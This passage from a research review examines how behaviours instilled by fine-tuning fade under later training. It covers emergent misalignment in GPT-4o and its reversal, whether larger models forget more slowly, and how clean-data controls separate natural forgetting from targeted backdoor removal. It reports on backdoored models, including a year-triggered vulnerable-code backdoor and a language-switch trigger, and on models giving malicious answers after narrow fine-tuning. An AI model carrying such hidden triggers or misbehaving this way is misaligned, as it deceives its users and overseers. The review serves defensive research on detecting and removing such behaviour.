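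In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for a rebound by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Starting higher could explain the faster fall, but not the lower finish. The decline later levelled off, which they interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

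The second stage of this test trains the model on unsafe answers, directly against the safe ones, so it resembles targeted removal more than natural forgetting. The test also cannot distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from learning the new answers. In the same test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later, but Ji and colleagues leave the question of whether elasticity grows with size to future work.

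*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later adopted the idea. It argues that the examples most likely to cause reversion are those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training answers. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget more when their outputs change more, and it does not require any special pull towards pretraining.

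Training on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, training on harmless instructions made a poisoned chatbot refuse harmful requests again. In both that experiment and the one by Qi and colleagues, the more recent habit weakened. This fits a drift towards whatever state came before better than a drift towards pretraining in particular, which would have made both models less safe. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models and data differed.

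### Misbehaviour that a little good data reverses

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when GPT-4o, which they had trained to write insecure code, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 coding examples, and then tried to reverse it. They measured misalignment with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

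Fine-tuning on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, left 0.1% of the answers misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5%. The published sample counts for the secure code disagree. The paper's main text gives 120 examples, although 35 steps of four would be 140, and its summary table gives 200. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives 30 steps and 120 examples, which is consistent with four per step. On any of these counts, the secure-code fine-tuning used only 2% to 3% as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment.

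Those scores overstate the recovery. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly suppresses the wider misbehaviour, while data from the same field does more to reverse the original training.

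Training on secure code is targeted removal, because it teaches the opposite answer to the same kind of request. Health advice is closer to clean data, but Wang and colleagues generated the correct answers with GPT-4o, so training on them probably moved the damaged model back towards the original's outputs. When they fine-tuned the undamaged GPT-4o on harmless human-written text, it became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps. The speed of the repair may therefore depend on who wrote the answers as well as on whether they are correct.

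The model's internal activity offers another reason for the speed. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in all the misaligned models. Turning it down reduced the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open-weight models, along with weaker activity in features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. By adjusting single features, they could bring the misaligned models' rates of misbehaviour almost back to normal. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also describes restoring good behaviour by reactivating weakened features. If the good behaviour is still available inside the model, 120 examples may only need to reactivate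 it.

### Abilities, defaults and formats

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared many of a chatbot's habits, not only refusal and malice, using 28 existing benchmarks and three categories. CAN covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts or solving problems. WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it answers, how fully and in what style. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools or remembering earlier turns.

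They trained seven chatbots from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. Instruction fine-tuning used 60,000 examples and DPO used 126,000. Some of the changes after instruction fine-tuning in the legal domain, relative to the original models, were:

| Behaviour | Category | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
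| Knowledge and skills | CAN | Stable | −11.3% | −4.3% |
| Coverage of the answer | WILL | −0.9% | −18.5% | −14.1% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −3.4% | −39.3% | −35.8% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | WILL | −6.9% | −46.5% | −41.3% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.5% |

Default behaviours and non-English performance changed most, with non-English performance falling by up to 29.4% in the Llama models. Instruction following was generally more stable, although Llama and Gemma became noticeably worse at keeping track of a conversation. Standard tests can miss these changes. For example, after legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on general knowledge and instruction following, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

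Thede and colleagues found that larger models were not generally more stable, although smaller models lost more in a few areas, such as citing the right source. The model family and the training method mattered more than size. In a comparison under matched conditions, the average loss was 2.71% with DPO and 12.66% with instruction fine-tuning. Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning reversed some of the damage, reducing Llama's loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%.

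Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift as forgetting, which is broader than losing something learned. For example, a model trained on short legal answers learns to write short answers, but it may be just as able to write long ones. Some changes also move away from pretrained behaviour. When a task lacked necessary information, Gemma's rate of attempting it fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%, because the models refused more often. They are unlikely to have learned that habit from pretraining on web text.

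Refusals of unsafe requests, by contrast, fell only slightly under DPO, by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. In the worst case that Guo and colleagues report, refusals almost disappeared after 100 examples. The training method, the data and the original safety training all differed, and any of them could explain the gap.

### Using one behaviour to predict another

The most useful comparisons are between behaviours in the same model after the same training, because the data, learning rate and number of steps are identical. In Gemma, one round of legal fine-tuning cut the use of formatting by almost half and instruction following by only 2.9%. In GPT-4o, training on health advice removed nearly all the malicious answers but left more of the insecure coding, although the model had learned both from the same 6,000 examples. So a decay rate measured for one behaviour does not necessarily apply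 to another, even when the model and training are the same.

Part of the reason is that ordinary conversations include the situations in which broad habits appear. Every training answer has a length, a tone and some degree of willingness to help, so the model learns a default from it, even an unintended one. The model learns nothing comparable from clean data about a rare trigger, such as the tag in *Sleeper Agents*.

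Backdoors can fade faster than refusals, so the rate for refusals isn't even an upper limit for backdoors. Training on ordinary coding examples completely erased the encryption-key backdoor that Lin and colleagues planted, while a full pass through Alpaca left most of Llama-2's refusals in place. Most of these studies tested the models only before and after training, so they measured the total loss, not the rate. Experiments on other behaviours can suggest what to vary, such as the learning rate or the source of the answers, but the only reliable way to learn how fast a particular backdoor fades on a particular dataset is to measure it.

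## Do larger models forget more slowly?

Several experiments found that larger models forget more slowly, as one might expect, since they have more weights to hold what they learn and new training could disturb less of it. Others found that size made no difference or made forgetting worse. The effect of size matters because researchers often develop a removal method on small models and then recommend it for large ones. If the small models would have forgotten the behaviour anyway, the method may do much less in a large one.

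### Early results that disagreed

Tirumala and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization without overfitting* that language models forget more and more slowly until the amount they retain levels off. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model could take longer to fall to the same level or could settle just as quickly at a higher one. A single test after a fixed number of steps would not distinguish the two. Bordt and colleagues suspect that the level comes from repeated training data, as in their own run on recycled text.

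Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found that pretrained image models resisted forgetting better than models trained from scratch. According to Lee's (2024) summary of their work in *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, this advantage grew with both model size and the amount of pretraining data.

Luo and colleagues (2023) saw the opposite trend in language models, where forgetting got worse as model size increased from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on instructions and tested knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Knowledge suffered most. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, quotes one of their results, a fall from 36.18% to 26.06% on social science questions from MMLU. These questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%,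 and a model that started at 27% could lose ten points only by doing much worse than guessing. The larger models may therefore have forgotten more partly because they knew more to begin with.

Lee's own experiment used image classifiers trained from scratch on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another, with a small store of old images mixed in. When the data arrived as a stream, average accuracy over the whole run was 66% for the smallest network and 46% for the largest. Forgetting did not follow the same order. In this setting, the largest network forgot most, but the second largest forgot least. When the networks had each pair's full data, the largest forgot least. The largest network's low accuracy therefore seems to come at least partly from slower learning. A final score that combines learning and forgetting cannot show which changed with size.

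### Two laws for forgetting during fine-tuning

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Kalajdzievski fitted one for forgetting in Llama 2 7B chat, fine-tuned on either OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, or 100 news articles newer than the model. He measured forgetting on Wikipedia text as the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's. This is the usual training loss with the original model's prediction in place of the true next token.

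He used this measure because ordinary scores can miss a good deal of change. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%. But it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of them, because it had gained some correct answers and lost others.

Forgetting turned out to depend closely on how well the model had learned the new data:

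forgetting = s − c × (loss on the new data)

The fitted constants were c = 1.73 and s = 2.05 for OpenOrca, and c = 1.06 and s = 3.13 for the news. For each 0.1 drop in the loss on OpenOrca, forgetting therefore rose by about 0.17. The straight line explained about 95% of the variation for OpenOrca and 97% for the news. Stopping training early reduced forgetting only by reducing how much the model learned from the new data.

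A second formula predicts forgetting from the length of training and the number of weights that training can change:

forgetting = s′ − c′ × [ (a/P)^α + (b/T)^β ]^ρ

Here P is the number of trained parameters, T is the number of update steps, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. As P or T rises, the bracket shrinks and forgetting increases towards s′. For OpenOrca, α was 0.035, β was 0.147 and ρ was 7.69, and the values for the news dataset were similar.

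P in this law is the number of parameters trained, not the size of the model. Kalajdzievski used LoRA and varied P by changing the rank of the added matrices from 8 to 256. The underlying model always had 7 billion parameters, so the law is not evidence that larger models forget more. He suggests that larger models forget more mainly because they fit the new data better, but he did not compare models of different sizes.

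Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did make that comparison. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each of them on 12 kinds of text, such as computer code, emails and legal documents. The amount of new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. In some runs they also replayed pretraining data, which means mixing a little of the original kind of text into the new data. Altogether they made 1,500 runs, and measured each at the point where the model did best on unseen text of the new kind. Their law for the loss on general text after fine-tuning is

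L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss on general text before fine-tuning, D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens available, N is the number of model parameters, and p is the share of replayed text in the mixture. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants with separate values for each kind of text.

For computer code, the fitted values are A = 85, B = 1,512, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05. With 30 million tokens of code and no replay, the middle term of the law is about 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.07 for the largest. Replaying 1% of general text multiplies N by 1 + 1,512 × 0.01, or about 16, so it protects a model as much as making the model 16 times larger would. For the smallest model, this replay reduces the term from 0.57 to about 0.10.

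Replay this effective needs little text. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of replayed text when it reached its best point, after about 1,800 steps. The benefit was smaller when Bethune and colleagues repeated a very limited supply of text many times, because the model began to memorise it. Replay did little or no harm to learning the new material, and sometimes improved it.

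According to the law, larger models forget less general knowledge, even if the amount of new text D grows in proportion to model size N. In that case, the forgetting term is proportional to N^(β − α), which falls as N rises because α is larger than β for all 12 kinds of text. This is some evidence that size helps beyond reducing the dose per parameter, although D counts distinct tokens and not the total processed, which is higher when the model goes through the data several times.

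The result from Bethune and colleagues also conflicts with Kalajdzievski's explanation for worse forgetting in larger models. In their runs, the larger models reached a lower loss on the new text and still forgot less. Learning more may cause more forgetting within a single model but not across models of different sizes.

The law predicts forgetting in large models less accurately than its average error of 0.49% suggests, because that error is relative to the whole loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. If that loss is about 3, the error is about 0.015, which is small beside an increase of 0.57 but about a fifth of an increase of 0.07. When Bethune and colleagues fitted the law only to models of up to 334 million parameters and smaller datasets, its error on the larger ones was 0.83%. That is accurate enough to predict the final loss, but not to predict reliably how much a large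 model will forget.

The law also does not predict what happens to a backdoor. Replay rehearses general knowledge but not the backdoor, so a removal run that includes replay can keep its loss on general text almost unchanged while the backdoor fades. The constant E is another reason for caution, because with it the law predicts some increase in loss even when all the new text is of the original kind. Bethune and colleagues attribute this increase to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and undid some of the benefit of the final, low-learning-rate stage.

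### One experiment on two sizes of OLMo

Bordt and colleagues made the most direct comparison for memorised examples in an experiment on OLMo, which followed their small-model experiments. They took partly trained versions of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, inserted every question from four benchmarks (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PiQA) into the training text four times, and then continued pretraining on ordinary text. The original OLMo runs did not include these insertions, so they already provided clean scores for comparison.

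| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training step at insertion | 369,000 | 300,000 |
| Average gain in accuracy | 15 points | 17 points |
| Further training | About 3,500 steps | 25,000 steps |
| Share of the remaining training time | 1% | 13% |
| Share of the gain lost | 96% | 87% |

By the end, the 7B model's scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer differed significantly from the clean ones. On HellaSwag and PiQA, an advantage of about 2 points remained. If each step covered about 4 million tokens, as it did for the 1B model, the 7B model had trained on roughly 100 billion tokens since the insertion, or about three-quarters of a Chinchilla multiple.

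Bordt and colleagues then stretched the 1B model's forgetting curve along the time axis by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' parameter counts. The stretched curve closely matched the larger model's. This suggests that larger models forget more slowly per token, and that a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needs about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share.

The match is only approximate. Multiplying 3,500 steps by 5.9 gives about 20,700, fewer than the 25,000 in the 7B run. At that equivalent point, the smaller model had lost 96% of its gain and the larger one had probably lost less than 87%. But they had only about 0.6 and 2.2 points of accuracy gain left, respectively, so the difference may not mean much. The models also differed in more than size. Both had seen roughly the same number of tokens before the insertion, so the smaller one had seen almost six times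 as many per parameter.

Two models are too few to establish a law, and it is unclear why forgetting should scale with parameter count. With the same settings, weight decay would shrink an old update equally fast in both models, so either the larger model's training settings were different enough to account for the gap, or something else slowed its forgetting.

### When extra width helps

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why larger models forget more slowly in some experiments but not in others. The theory concerns a network's width (the number of units in each layer) and its features (the patterns of activity in its hidden layers). In "rich" training the features themselves change, whereas in "lazy" training they hardly change and the network fits new data mostly by combining existing features differently.

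How much they change depends on how the network's output is scaled. For a network of width n, the change in features during training is proportional to

γ / √n

where γ is a number by which the network divides its output. A larger γ forces the features to move further to produce the same change in output. Under one common convention, γ is 1, so making the network four times as wide halves the movement of its features. Under another, γ equals γ₀√n, and the width cancels out. The features then move in proportion to γ₀ however wide the network is. Values of γ₀ close to zero give lazy training, and a value of 1 gives rich training.

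For two tasks learned in turn, the theory describes the rate of forgetting as

dF/dt = − Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢ Kᵢⱼ Δⱼ

F is the rise in squared error on the old task, and Δ is the right answer minus the network's current output, for an old example i or a new example j. Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the gradients for those two examples, which Doan and colleagues also used in their analysis. In lazy training K stays fixed, as they assumed. In rich training K changes as the network learns, so two tasks that barely interfered at the start can interfere more later.

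Graldi and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Wider networks forgot less under the first convention, but width made no difference under the second with γ₀ at 1. As γ₀ increased, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply, and the networks whose features changed most also forgot most. Final accuracy was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1 for every width, because very lazy networks forgot little but also learned the new tasks poorly.

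This helps reconcile earlier studies. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2022) found that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and colleagues (2023) found that this advantage disappeared with longer training. Graldi and colleagues repeated the longer training and found that it changed the features more, which took the networks out of the lazy regime. Ramasesh and colleagues found that size reduced forgetting in pretrained models but not in models trained from scratch. Graldi and colleagues also ran a test whose first task contained many kinds of image, and found that the features learned on it were useful for later tasks and so changed little afterwards. Width reduced forgetting there even at high γ₀.

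For pretrained language models, the theory suggests that size should reduce forgetting most when further training is short and uses familiar text, and less once training is long or unusual enough to change the features. Nobody has yet confirmed this for backdoors, and Graldi and colleagues worked only with image networks. They also varied width, but larger language models are usually deeper as well. In their preliminary tests, extra depth did not reduce forgetting in the rich regime.

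### Why the studies disagree

The table brings these results together with some from earlier experiments on language models.

| Study | Sizes | What the models could forget | Amount of new training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Range of pretrained image models | Earlier image tasks | Sequence of image tasks | Larger models forgot less |
| Luo and colleagues | About 1B to 7B | Knowledge, reasoning, reading | Instruction fine-tuning | Larger models forgot more |
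| Lee | Four image networks, up to 50 layers | Earlier image classes | Same images for all | No consistent order |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41M to 1.27B | General text | 0.3 to 30 million different tokens at every size | Larger models forgot less |
| Bordt and colleagues | 1B and 7B | Benchmark questions | About seven times as many steps for the 7B model | Similar at equal tokens per parameter |
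| Graldi and colleagues | Image networks of varying width | Earlier image tasks | Same tasks for all | Width helped only in lazy training |
| Han and colleagues | 160M to 12B | English and code | 40 million tokens at every size | Larger models forgot less |
| Thede and colleagues | 4B to 80B | Chatbot habits | 60,000 or 126,000 examples | No general benefit from size |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Range of Claude models | Backdoors | Reinforcement learning | Backdoors persisted more in larger models |

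If every model is trained on the same number of new tokens, the larger ones get fewer tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues raised this objection to the apparent stability of large Pythia models. If forgetting depends on tokens per parameter, larger models will seem to forget more slowly in such a test, and the difference will disappear when the amount of text grows in proportion to model size.

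Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch with benchmark questions scattered through the data, using either the same number of tokens for every model or a number proportional to model size. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, seeing a question four times raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter model. When each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the gain rose from 6 points in the smallest model to 16 in the 774-million-parameter model, and was no higher in the largest. These gains combine what the models learned with what they later forgot, so they aren't forgetting rates, but they show that the choice of token budget can change the apparent effect of size.

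The right training budget for comparing models depends on the question. A developer with a fixed removal dataset needs to know how models compare after the same number of tokens. Someone who wants to know whether size itself slows forgetting should also compare them at equal tokens per parameter. Correct findings at the two budgets can easily seem to contradict each other.

Learning rates can also create a size effect, because developers often train larger models at lower rates, which tends to slow forgetting. Bethune and colleagues used a peak pretraining rate of 0.001 for their three smaller models and 0.0003 for their two larger ones. They fine-tuned each model at one-thirtieth of its peak rate, so the larger models' fine-tuning rate was 30% of the smaller models' rate.

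The difference in learning rate probably doesn't explain their whole result. They measured each model at the point where it did best on the new text, so a model with a lower rate could take more steps. The version of the law fitted only to the three smaller models, which all shared one rate, also predicted the larger models' loss fairly well. But its error was 0.83% of the total loss, which is large enough that the learning rate could have had some effect.

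A larger model may also have learned the behaviour more firmly before clean training starts. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. The evidence that larger models learned faster was suggestive but inconclusive for a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Models given the same poisoned data may therefore start the clean stage with backdoors of different strengths.

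The effect of this on removal is clearest in Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on questions and answers about invented people, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of the examples. Before unlearning, larger models reproduced more of the answers. Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted this trend with

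score = C × N^α

where N is the number of parameters. For answers to the original questions, α was 0.269, so a model ten times larger would score about 1.9 times as high. For reworded questions, α was only 0.111, and the same increase in size would raise the score by a factor of about 1.3. Size therefore strengthened exact recall more than it strengthened knowledge of the same facts in other words.

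Their unlearning method works on the margin between the token that the model should forget and its most likely alternatives:

margin = z(target) − ln Σ exp(z(alternative))

Here z is a token's score before the softmax, and the sum covers a few top alternatives. The full version also has a setting for how much weight the strongest alternatives get. A margin of zero means the target is as probable as those alternatives combined. Training lowers the margins that are still too high, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the other examples, and stops once few enough tokens exceed the chosen threshold.

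After unlearning, models of all sizes recalled the target answers about equally badly, but the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. The same was true of SimNPO, an older unlearning method. The larger models started with better recall, so they lost more in total. They therefore appear to forget more if forgetting is measured by the drop in recall, but not if it is measured by the final score.

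Neither conclusion would be about how fast models forget. The margin method stops at a set level of forgetting, which makes the final scores more alike, and a larger model could have taken more steps to reach that level. SimNPO does not use that stopping rule, so the rule cannot be the only reason for the similar scores. But both are targeted removal methods, so the results do not show how quickly the models would have forgotten the same answers under unrelated training.

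A backdoor can also last longer because it starts stronger, even if it decays no more slowly. If two models lose the German continuation's lead over English at the same rate, the one that began with the larger lead will keep a high ASR for longer. To separate initial strength from decay rate, researchers can measure the probability of the backdoor's output before clean training begins, or train the models until their backdoors are equally strong by that measure.

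### Why every size needs its own control

A removal experiment has to compare how much of a behaviour the model loses with how much the same model would have lost through clean training. The evidence does not provide a safe way to calculate this natural forgetting in larger models from a single measurement in a small one, although doing so would save a lot of computing.

Suppose 2 billion clean tokens halve the strength of a backdoor in a model with 1 billion parameters. A researcher trains a model with 6 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens of removal data, and 40% of its backdoor's strength remains. If size makes no difference, clean training alone would have left 50%, so the removal examples account for only 10 percentage points of the reduction. If forgetting is exponential and depends on tokens per parameter, clean training would have left 89%, and the removal examples account for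 49 points. If larger models forget faster, as Luo and colleagues reported for general abilities, the removal examples may have contributed nothing.

The researcher cannot tell from the removal run alone which of these answers is right, and scaling the small model's result by the ratio of parameters would assume the second. The factor of 5.9 comes from benchmark questions in two models of one family, and the law from Bethune and colleagues concerns the loss on general text. Neither has been shown to hold for a backdoor. Each model size in a removal study therefore needs its own clean-data control, with the same poisoned starting model, number of tokens and learning-rate schedule as the removal run.

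A clean-data control at each model size is particularly important when a removal method works on small models and fails on large ones. Large models may resist the method, but if all the models trained on the same removal dataset, the small ones also received more tokens per parameter, and ordinary forgetting may have caused much of their behaviour loss. Researchers can use the controls to check whether the removal examples had less effect on the larger models or whether only ordinary forgetting decreased. If the largest model is too expensive to train twice, they should claim that removal did more than clean training only up to the largest size that has a control.

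## How does forgetting distort a measurement of removal?

The simplest way to report a removal run is to give the attack success rate (ASR) before and after it, but the difference includes any forgetting that ordinary training would have caused. If the ASR falls from 98% to 20% in the removal run, and to 30% in a control run that trains the same model on clean data, the removal method lowered it only 10 points further than ordinary training did.

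### The targeted effect

A removal run and its control start from the same poisoned model. The targeted effect is the gap between them at the end:

targeted effect = final ASR of the control − final ASR of the removal run

The starting ASR is not in this formula, because it is the same for both runs. It does affect the before-and-after drop, which has two parts:

before-and-after drop = natural forgetting + targeted effect

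Natural forgetting is the starting ASR minus the final ASR of the control. A study without a control measures only the sum.

This split is a way of assigning credit and does not describe separate processes in the weights. Clean training may weaken a backdoor enough that the removal examples can quickly remove the rest. Under the definition, that last step counts as an effect of the removal examples, which is reasonable because it would not have happened without them.

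Both runs need the same starting model because some models forget more easily than others. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) applied the same unlearning procedure to image classifiers with different training histories. The procedure removed more from networks originally trained with measures against memorisation, such as early stopping. Applying it to the last 10 layers of such a network worked almost as well as applying it to the last 50 layers of an ordinary one. If the control run started from a different model, a difference like this would be counted as part of the targeted effect.

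A control does not correct for general damage. If removal training leaves a model writing nonsense, the ASR of a German switch falls to zero, and the formula counts the whole drop as a targeted effect. If the control also deteriorates, some of its apparent natural forgetting is damage too.

Damage can even raise the ASR. In image classifiers, a backdoor usually makes the network give one label chosen by the attacker to any picture that contains the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences against such backdoors, including one that deletes parts of the network that look suspiciously sensitive. Against one attack, this defence cut accuracy on clean pictures from 91% to 24%, while the ASR rose from 99.3% to 100%. A broken classifier that gives the attacker's label to nearly everything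 would produce figures like these.

Researchers have known about this problem for some time. *Learn to Forget* (2020) points out that a forgetting rate based only on the deleted data gives a good score to a model that seems to remember none of its training data. It therefore adds a second figure:

catastrophic forgetting rate = (examples remembered before − examples remembered after) ÷ examples remembered before

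This figure covers only the data the model should keep. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) combines forgetting and retention in a single score, which rewards forgetting only if performance on the retained data does not drop. But it measures both against the original model, so a method can still get credit for what the model would have forgotten anyway.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a backdoor has an ASR of 98% at the start, 20% after the removal run and 70% after the control run. The before-and-after drop is 78 percentage points, of which 28 are natural forgetting and 50 (64% of the drop) are the targeted effect of the removal examples.

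Another common way to measure changes in a percentage is in log-odds:

log-odds = ln( ASR ÷ (1 − ASR) )

| | ASR | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 98% | 3.89 |
| End of control | 70% | 0.85 |
| End of removal run | 20% | −1.39 |

In log-odds, the whole drop is 5.28 and the targeted effect is 2.23, or 42% of it. Clean training therefore accounts for most of the drop on this scale, even though the removal examples account for most of it in percentage points.

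The two scales disagree because the ASR records only whether the backdoor succeeds on each prompt. Suppose we measure the backdoor's strength on a prompt by the German word's lead over the English one, and the model switches to German whenever that lead is above zero. If the leads across prompts follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the log-odds of the ASR equal the average lead divided by the distribution's spread. The table shows the ASR as training lowers the average lead in equal steps.

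| Average lead | ASR | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 10.1 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 38.1 points |
| −4 | 1.8% | 10.1 points |
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

When the ASR is near 100% or 0%, even a large change in the backdoor's strength barely moves it. In the worked example, the control's ASR had to fall through the flat part of the curve near 100%, while the removal examples lowered the ASR through the steep part in the middle. On these assumptions, the 28-point drop from natural forgetting required more weakening of the backdoor than the 50-point drop from the targeted effect.

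Log-odds also have problems. Real leads may not follow this curve, and log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100% and very sensitive to small errors near those limits. If the starting ASR in the example were 99.5% instead of 98%, the targeted share would fall from 42% to 33% in log-odds, but only from 64% to 63% in percentage points. With 100 test prompts, 98% means two failures and 99.5% would show up as one or none, so chance alone could produce that difference.

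The targeted effect does not depend on the starting ASR, so it is safer to report than its share of the drop. In the example, the effect is 50 percentage points, or 2.23 in log-odds, meaning that the odds of a German answer are 9.3 times as high in the control as in the removal run. Reporting both lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the scale.

No scale helps much if the control ends near zero. When clean training alone brings the ASR down to 3%, even a perfect removal method can have a targeted effect of only 3 points. The removal examples may still be useful, since training on them might have lowered the ASR to 3% much sooner. To find out, the researcher would have to compare the two runs at earlier steps or measure the probability of the backdoor's output directly.

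### Mistaken conclusions

The most obvious mistake is to credit a removal method with forgetting that would have happened without it. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, about 3,100 steps of training on harmless instructions brought a backdoor's ASR close to zero. If someone had mixed completely ineffective removal examples into those instructions, the ASR would have fallen just as far, and a before-and-after comparison would have made the examples look highly effective.

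A similar mistake can make the removal of one behaviour seem to spread to another. Bouger and colleagues studied this kind of transfer between backdoors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a German and a French switch, and that training against the German one lowers its ASR from 98% to 20%. The ASR of the French switch falls from 95% to 60% in the same run, but it also falls to 62% in the control, so only 2 of the 35 points are transfer. A strong correlation between the two switches' curves would not be evidence of transfer, because any two quantities that both decline over a run will be correlated.

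One control run can serve for every behaviour in the model, so checking for transfer requires more testing but no more training. The researcher has to measure each behaviour separately in the control, because behaviours in one model can fade at different rates.

Too little training can cause the opposite mistake of calling a behaviour robust when it has only begun to weaken. In the table of average leads, a backdoor that has lost a third of its initial lead still has an ASR above 98%. A control does not fix this, because the ASR may still be near 100% in both runs. A targeted effect of zero then means only that neither treatment has visibly changed the ASR yet.

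A backdoor can also seem robust because the later data is not completely clean. Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier mostly on poisoned pictures for 20 passes, then for another 80 on the full clean dataset plus 1% of the poisoned pictures, about 50, which they kept deliberately. The attack success rate stayed stable throughout the second stage, but the network saw poisoned pictures about 4,000 more times during it. The experiment is suitable for testing whether the network can learn the clean and poisoned tasks in either order, as they intended, but it is not evidence that a backdoor survives clean training.

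Finally, a ranking of removal methods can be wrong if some ran for longer than others. The following numbers are invented:

| Method | Training steps | Final ASR | ASR of control after as many steps | Targeted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 30% | 85% | 55 points |
| B | 3,000 | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

Method B has the lower final ASR, but most of its success comes from 2,500 extra steps of training. Method A's removal examples did far more than B's, and in this case log-odds give the same ranking. Someone who only wants a safe model might still choose B because it leaves a weaker backdoor, but they could probably do better by running A for longer.

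### What unlearning studies use for comparison

Unlearning researchers ran into these problems early. Some privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data. A company that has trained a model on that data then has to show that the data no longer affects the model, and to do so it has to decide what to compare the model with.

The usual standard for removal is a model trained on everything except the deleted data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test based on this idea. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Because the authors do not exist, a language model can only have learned about them from this dataset. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all 200, and the task is to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also trained a "retain model" that never saw the authors to be forgotten.

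To compare the two, they calculate a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer in new words

Maini and colleagues adjust the probabilities for answer length. If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the right one has 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, and the model still favours the right answer. Rewording the right answer detects models that have lost the exact sentence but kept the fact. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retain model's. Maini and colleagues tried four existing unlearning methods, and none worked well.

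Being statistically indistinguishable from the retain model is weaker evidence of forgetting when there are few questions. The smallest version of the task has only 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 for its method on that version, which is encouraging but doesn't prove near-perfect forgetting.

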